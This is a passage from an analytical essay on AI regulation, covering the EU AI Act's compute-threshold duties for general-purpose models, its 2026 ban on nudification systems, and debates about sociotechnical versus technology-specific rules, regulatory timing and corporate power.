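The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its intended use. This left no obvious place for general-purpose AI models, which people use to write code, letters, poems and legal advice. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators added separate duties for the companies that provide such models. All of them must supply technical documentation and instructions, publish a summary of their training data and follow copyright law, with some exceptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must also evaluate such a model, test it against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

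These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the amended timetable that Eduverse reproduces in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendments changed how the Commission assesses codes of practice for general-purpose models, but they did not change Article 3(1) or Articles 51 to 55, which contain the threshold and the duties. So as of December 2026, the most technology-specific part of the Act applies, but the high-risk rules, its largest body of use-based duties, do not.

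France, Germany and Italy opposed this approach during negotiations on the Act. They argued that two tiers of duties for models would violate the Act's technology neutrality, because it regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". DOT Europe, which represents Internet companies, made a similar complaint with other industry groups.

They were partly right about neutrality, since a threshold for training computation does single out one kind of AI. But legislators wanted neutrality largely to make the law future-proof, and the policy documents around the Act mostly treat the two as the same thing. An Act confined to intended uses would have been out of date before most of it applied, because it would have missed the most important AI products of the decade. By adding technology-specific rules, legislators made the Act less neutral but wider in scope and more future-proof.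 This wider coverage does not establish that the Act's duties reduce harm.

The case for these upstream rules is that many of a general-purpose model's risks don't depend on any one use. If a model gives anyone instructions for attacking a power grid, every product built on it carries that danger. Some abilities also surprise developers, so a legislature can't list and regulate every use in advance.

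Critics reply that rules on models can burden useful applications and still miss the harm. The cost of compliance falls on everything people build with the model, including translation tools and spelling checkers. Small models can also do great harm. A fraudster can imitate a voice with a model trained on a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations, and the systemic-risk duties would not normally apply to that model.

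Upstream rules therefore suit faults in the model itself better than harms that arise from a particular setting. The 10^25 threshold separates the two only roughly, because it sorts models by the amount of computation used to train them. It is precise and practicable by Schuett's criteria, since a developer can estimate the figure before training begins. Whether it is over-inclusive or under-inclusive depends on how well computation tracks danger, which changes as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation.

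The AI Act's threshold for training computation is in some ways safer than the old American limit on supercomputers. The Commission can change the figure without a new Act and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, while the provider of a model above it can argue that its model poses no such risk. But the American government also changed its figure repeatedly, while computer clusters showed that it was measuring the wrong thing. Something similar could happen with AI if developers got dangerous results from smaller models by giving them more time on each task or running many copies together, since neither method adds to the computation used in training.

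### A ban defined by harm

The EU has since added a very different kind of rule, a ban on "nudification" that began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission (2026) announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A companion ban covers child sexual abuse material. Neither ban sets a computing threshold or names a technique.

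Faked nude photographs are older than AI, but making a convincing one took skill and time until AI let almost anyone do it in seconds. The Brussels Times reported in *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) that users of Grok, the AI assistant on X, had generated thousands of nude images of people earlier in the year, some of them minors. In the recitals, the European Union justifies its ban on nudification tools by "technological and societal developments", including their widespread use, and by the humiliation and abuse that they make possible on a large scale. This is very close to a rationale based on sociotechnical change, because the ban responds to a practice that had spread and that existing prohibitions did not expressly cover.

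The exceptions also follow the purpose. The ban does not cover cartoonish pictures, images of unidentifiable people, images made with consent, or merely brightening an existing intimate picture. A doctor may sometimes use such a system on a patient who cannot consent. The recitals add that providers may keep developing the technical capability to generate images. But providers may not sell a system intended for nudification, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and so foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material without significant technical modification. Users break the ban only if they use a system for that purpose.

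The rule on missing safeguards makes the objection of France, Germany and Italy look too simple. It addresses a harmful use but also places duties on the people who design the system, and the recitals suggest that they clean their training data and train the system to refuse. Whom a law binds is a separate choice from what it forbids, so legislators can put duties on developers without regulating "the technology as such". The general-purpose rules might have drawn less criticism if they had named the harms as clearly as this rule does.

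Naming the harm makes a rule less certain. A developer can calculate whether a training run will exceed 10^25 operations, but may have to argue with a regulator about whether its safeguards were "reasonable and adequate". Each member state must also designate an authority to enforce the ban. The Brussels Times reported that in late November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for doing so.

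## Objections to the approach and the replies to them

Only some of the critics are responding to Bennett Moses or Maas. Rayón-Viña and Chesterman criticise Maas in their reviews of his book. *The technology triad* (Hopster and Maas, 2023) raises a difficulty about values that affects Maas's own framework. The writers who want special rules for AI as a technology, and those who want almost no new rules at all, are arguing against other people. Their arguments still matter because, if either group is right, lawmakers have little use for the idea of sociotechnical change.

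### Does the technology itself matter?

Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, argue that AI needs its own rules. Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, dismissed special law for cyberspace in 1996 as a "law of the horse", a comparison Bennett Moses also uses. Currie and colleagues reply that he was writing when digital systems were fairly simple. People often can't tell how a deep learning model reached its result, the model may keep changing after release, and hospitals, banks and courts have come to depend on such systems. They therefore want measures such as bias audits before sale, tests against deliberate attacks and a duty to explain how a model works.

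Opacity is the hardest of these features for Bennett Moses and Maas to address, because it comes from the technique itself. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a court each use a neural network that nobody can explain. A regulator who looks only at uses may treat this as three problems, though they share a cause and one rule might deal with them all.

Opacity creates a legal problem only where somebody needs reasons. A person who is refused a loan needs them, because discrimination is very hard to prove without knowing the reasons for the decision, but nobody needs to know why a spam filter rejected an advertisement for pills. When a bank replaces a loan officer, whom a court could question, with an opaque model, it changes what the applicant can prove. This sociotechnical change justifies a rule because the applicant loses a remedy. Hopster and Maas also point out that "AI" covers sub-technologies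 with quite different ethical features. Symbolic AI, for example, follows rules that people can usually read, so a law that covered all AI because of opacity would be over-inclusive.

Currie and colleagues accept some of this. They note that a chatbot for general questions may pose little risk, but could require strict oversight if people use it for legal or mental health advice. Some of their evidence for special treatment is also weak. One of their examples of AI's "far-reaching societal consequences" is a McDonald's tool that could not understand customers' orders, which gives little reason for a new branch of law.

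Leenes, who follows Bennett Moses, raises a more awkward objection. The second chapter of his textbook is about why technologies matter, and he observes in the preface that saying only the context of use matters doesn't tell a regulator what to look for. The absence of a driver in a self-driving car is important to the law, while the car's brand, colour and number of wheels are irrelevant. A regulator who knows nothing about the technology could miss the features that matter legally.

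Bennett Moses and Maas can accept this correction, since both begin their analysis with what a technology makes possible. A harder case is a system that would be dangerous however people meant to use it. Chesterman thinks the main gap in global AI governance is the lack of red lines, particularly against AI that people could neither control nor contain. The rationale for such a red line would still be to prevent harm, but it would have to target the technology itself. Bennett Moses's claim about targets therefore needs an exception, though her claim about rationale still holds.

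### Is existing law enough?

*Law Proofing the Future*, by the American law professor Gregory Dickinson, makes the opposite objection. Dickinson describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate, and traces it from the printing press through elevators and comic books to ChatGPT. But Dickinson argues that "Fraud is still fraud", and that courts can apply the general law of injury, contract and crime to new cases as they arise.

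Dickinson also argues that special statutes do harm. Legislators have to guess where a technology is heading, and may lock in an early design. Large technology companies have the most to gain from influencing the rules, so the rules tend to protect them from smaller rivals. Mistakes are hard to correct because American agencies face so many procedural requirements that they avoid making new rules. They rely instead on informal guidance, for which they are less accountable to the public.

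One of Dickinson's case studies is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984. Chesterman explains that the Act was flawed because, read literally, it threatened people with jail for sharing a password with their spouse or looking at non-work websites on an office computer.

Bennett Moses would agree with much of this, since she also holds that most existing law continues to apply to new devices and that statutes that use technological terms can become outdated. Leenes adds that some apparent gaps in the law are not real. People who treated "e-commerce" as something new could overlook existing rules on distance selling. Companies may also call for new law because they expect to benefit from it. In 2016, for example, Google's head of self-driving cars urged Congress to replace differing state rules with a single national framework, and Uber pressed for statutes that suited its business.

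Dickinson and Bennett Moses disagree about the remaining cases. Dickinson accepts that new technology sometimes requires new law, but wants such changes to be "rare, modest, and general". Bennett Moses doesn't start with a presumption against legislation. Courts can settle uncertainty about how a rule applies, but they may take years, and in *Davis v. Davis* three courts gave three different answers about the same embryos. Courts are also much less able to repair an outdated statute.

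Sometimes the general law is the problem. In 1893 Congress barred some railway employers from using the defence that injured workers had accepted the risk. Judges had created that defence, so there was little point in waiting for them to solve the problem.

Dickinson's warnings are therefore more useful as advice on how to make rules than as a reason to make almost none. Doing nothing also relies on a guess about where a technology is heading, and powerful companies can benefit from inaction too. Crootof and Ard point out that when there is no rule, the people a technology harms have to organise to get one.

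### Can regulators act in time?

David Collingridge described the problem of timing in 1980: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* presents the Collingridge dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control. To control a technology, a government needs technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. Political support is often easier to find before millions of people rely on a product.

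*Regulation of Emerging Risks* explains why American agencies had not regulated fracking, e-cigarettes or autonomous vehicles. The law requires an agency to have a good deal of information before it regulates, so the agency waits while the effects of a technology are uncertain. Meanwhile the new industry consolidates and gains political influence. By the time the agency has its evidence, the industry is strong enough to resist regulation.

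The dilemma is worse for the sociotechnical approach than for rules that name a technology. A rule about models above a certain size can apply on the day a company trains one, whereas a regulator who waits for people to change their behaviour will start later. Forecasts cannot reliably make up for this delay. Hopster and Maas admit that it is usually difficult to predict whether people will adopt a technology, and harder still to predict its effects on society. They give the example of the contraceptive pill, which changed sexual morals and helped emancipation movements far more than the activists who promoted it expected, even though those activists had social and moral goals.

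Maas acknowledges the dilemma but doesn't claim to escape it. According to Chesterman, Maas thinks the sociotechnical lens can help regulators decide when to act. They can use it to work out what to watch, such as how many police forces have begun to scan crowds, but not to determine how much evidence is enough.

Governments make mistakes both by regulating too soon and by waiting too long. Chesterman contrasts the United States' falling behind in stem-cell research after a 2001 moratorium with the worldwide struggle to deal with the harms of social media after two decades of inaction. Chesterman (2023) had already concluded that the real question is when to regulate emerging technologies, not whether to.

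The best reply is that governments needn't pick a single moment to regulate. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) rejects the choice between acting wrongly and not acting at all, because legislators can change a rule once they know more. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* likewise recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies. Under the sociotechnical approach, governments might start with duties that produce information, such as registering systems and reporting accidents, and add restrictions once they knew how people were using the systems.

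Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, also want lawmakers to learn from experience, but conclude that lawmakers should wait. They argue that early rules on tools such as AI companions cut the learning period short. This argument is less persuasive because governments do not learn automatically. If companies have no duty to report, they may be the only ones who know how their products affect people, and their industry grows more powerful while the government waits.

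Adaptive regulation has limits too. A legislature may never find time to revise a rule, and regulators cannot rely on learning from accidents if the first one could be a catastrophe. In that case, they have to act on a forecast. They can still ask what a technology will let people do and who could be harmed, but they lose much of the advantage of studying how people use it.

### Staff, skills and shifting values

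Rayón-Viña likes the way Maas asks what kind of problem a regulator faces, but thinks his framework requires analysis and coordination that many public administrations can't supply, especially where specialists are scarce and political pressure is strong. If a ministry had two officials working on AI, they would have to trace each application through the four levels of the stack, weigh six kinds of problem and find out what the transport, health and police regulators were seeing. Maas's book may not save them much time, since by Chesterman's count it has more than 600 pages and 3,000 footnotes, and Maas deliberately offers no simple policy blueprint.

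Maas's partial answer is to rely on "epistemic communities", networks of people with recognised expertise on a policy question, who could do the analysis and explain it to officials. Rayón-Viña objects that Maas says little about how to build this capacity or who would pay for and supervise the work. The omission is serious because many AI experts work for the companies that a government may want to regulate. Chesterman has a related worry about Maas's account of arms control, which depends on small, like-minded groups agreeing on norms that others are then expected to follow.

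A better answer is that the rival approaches need just as much expertise. Currie and colleagues report that many regulators lack the skill to audit opaque models, yet their programme of audits and tests would require much more auditing. Dickinson would leave most of the work to judges, who usually know less about AI than a specialist regulator. An office with two officials also has the most to gain from triage, provided it uses Maas's categories as a short checklist rather than a research programme. To ease coordination, a central authority could keep an overall view while each sector's regulator applied the rules in the field it knows, an arrangement Currie and colleagues favour.

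A regulator needs a standard for deciding whether a change is harmful, and Hopster and Maas argue that technology can alter that standard. They call a problem "first-order" if existing values and laws are adequate to deal with it, and a disruption "second-order" if technology puts those values or laws in doubt.

Their historical example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Many people used to think of privacy as secrecy, but this idea lost some of its appeal as digital services spread. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 to replace a 1995 directive, although an observer might have predicted that people would gradually stop caring about privacy. The new law was supposed to preserve privacy, but Hopster and Maas argue that it often protects something closer to the "appropriate flow" of information. It thus helped to establish a different idea of privacy,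 under which a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, even though the results are no longer secret in either case.

Hopster and Maas sketch this case without measuring how much the GDPR itself changed what Europeans mean by privacy. But if they are even partly right, it is harder to justify rules by a technology's effects on society. After ten years of police facial recognition, people may no longer expect to be anonymous in a crowd, and a regulator who asks them about it may conclude that they have lost nothing. This worsens the Collingridge dilemma, because a regulator who waits for better evidence may judge the technology by values that the technology has already changed.

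Hopster and Maas propose studying values, technology and law together. An analyst would pick a case of second-order disruption, compare how ethicists and lawyers explain it, and look for indirect effects that each group has missed. Hopster and Maas concede that a more complex model is less practicable, so their solution to shifting values would make the shortage of skilled staff worse.

Chesterman reports that Maas's book avoids discussing "substantive values or goals for AI regimes", because these may change over time. That is consistent with the article, but it leaves regulators to find their own standard. The rival approaches have the same difficulty, since a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care and a legislature banning a technique also rely on values that change. A regulator can still write down which interest a rule protects and why, so that later reviewers can tell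 whether the danger has gone or people have merely become used to it.

### Who has the power to act?

Chesterman thinks Maas says too little about power, and finds it striking that a book about the architectures of global AI governance never mentions who designs them. The word "we" appears more than 400 times in the book, often in statements about what "we" should do, and it hides the differences between states, international institutions and companies. States can regulate markets and control supplies that AI companies need, but a few companies decide what frontier AI (the most advanced models) to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Neither the states nor the companies necessarily have a reason to use their power for the common good.

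In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, for example, UN member states committed themselves to making their digital laws comply with international human rights law, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights. Governments can do more when they want to, as the United States showed by restricting exports of advanced chips, but their resolve may not last. In January 2025 the Biden administration also imposed controls on the weights of certain advanced models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it. It later arranged for the government to examine frontier models before release, but the scheme was voluntary and the benchmarking was classified.

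Much of this criticism concerns other parts of the book. Chesterman's main complaint is that Maas barely mentions the shift of power from governments to companies when discussing governance disruption. Rayón-Viña objects that the same discussion doesn't explain why those who profit from opacity or rapid change would accept limits. But Chesterman thinks the sociotechnical lens could help regulators decide where to direct their limited attention. Bennett Moses also writes mainly about national law, and it is easier to say who "we" are within one country, where a legislature can make binding law.

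The sociotechnical approach can also take account of private power. Maas includes changes in power structures among the impacts at the top of his stack, so a regulator could treat the concentration of AI in a few companies as a structural shift. Leenes goes further and counts companies such as Google and Meta among the most influential regulators.

Even so, part of the criticism does apply to the sociotechnical lens. A regulator studying a model's effects on society often depends on the company for information about how people use it, and can't observe those effects until the company releases the model. Power also limits the choice of whom to regulate. Suppose a small country's hospitals buy a faulty diagnostic model from abroad. The country's regulator may correctly decide that rules for the developer would be best, but have real authority only over the hospitals. The EU is in a stronger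 position because few large developers want to lose access to its market.

Chesterman imagines Maas replying that he is writing about the technology rather than the people and corporations developing it. That would be a poor defence of an approach that asks regulators to look beyond the technology to the people around it, because those people include those who decide what to build and when to release it.
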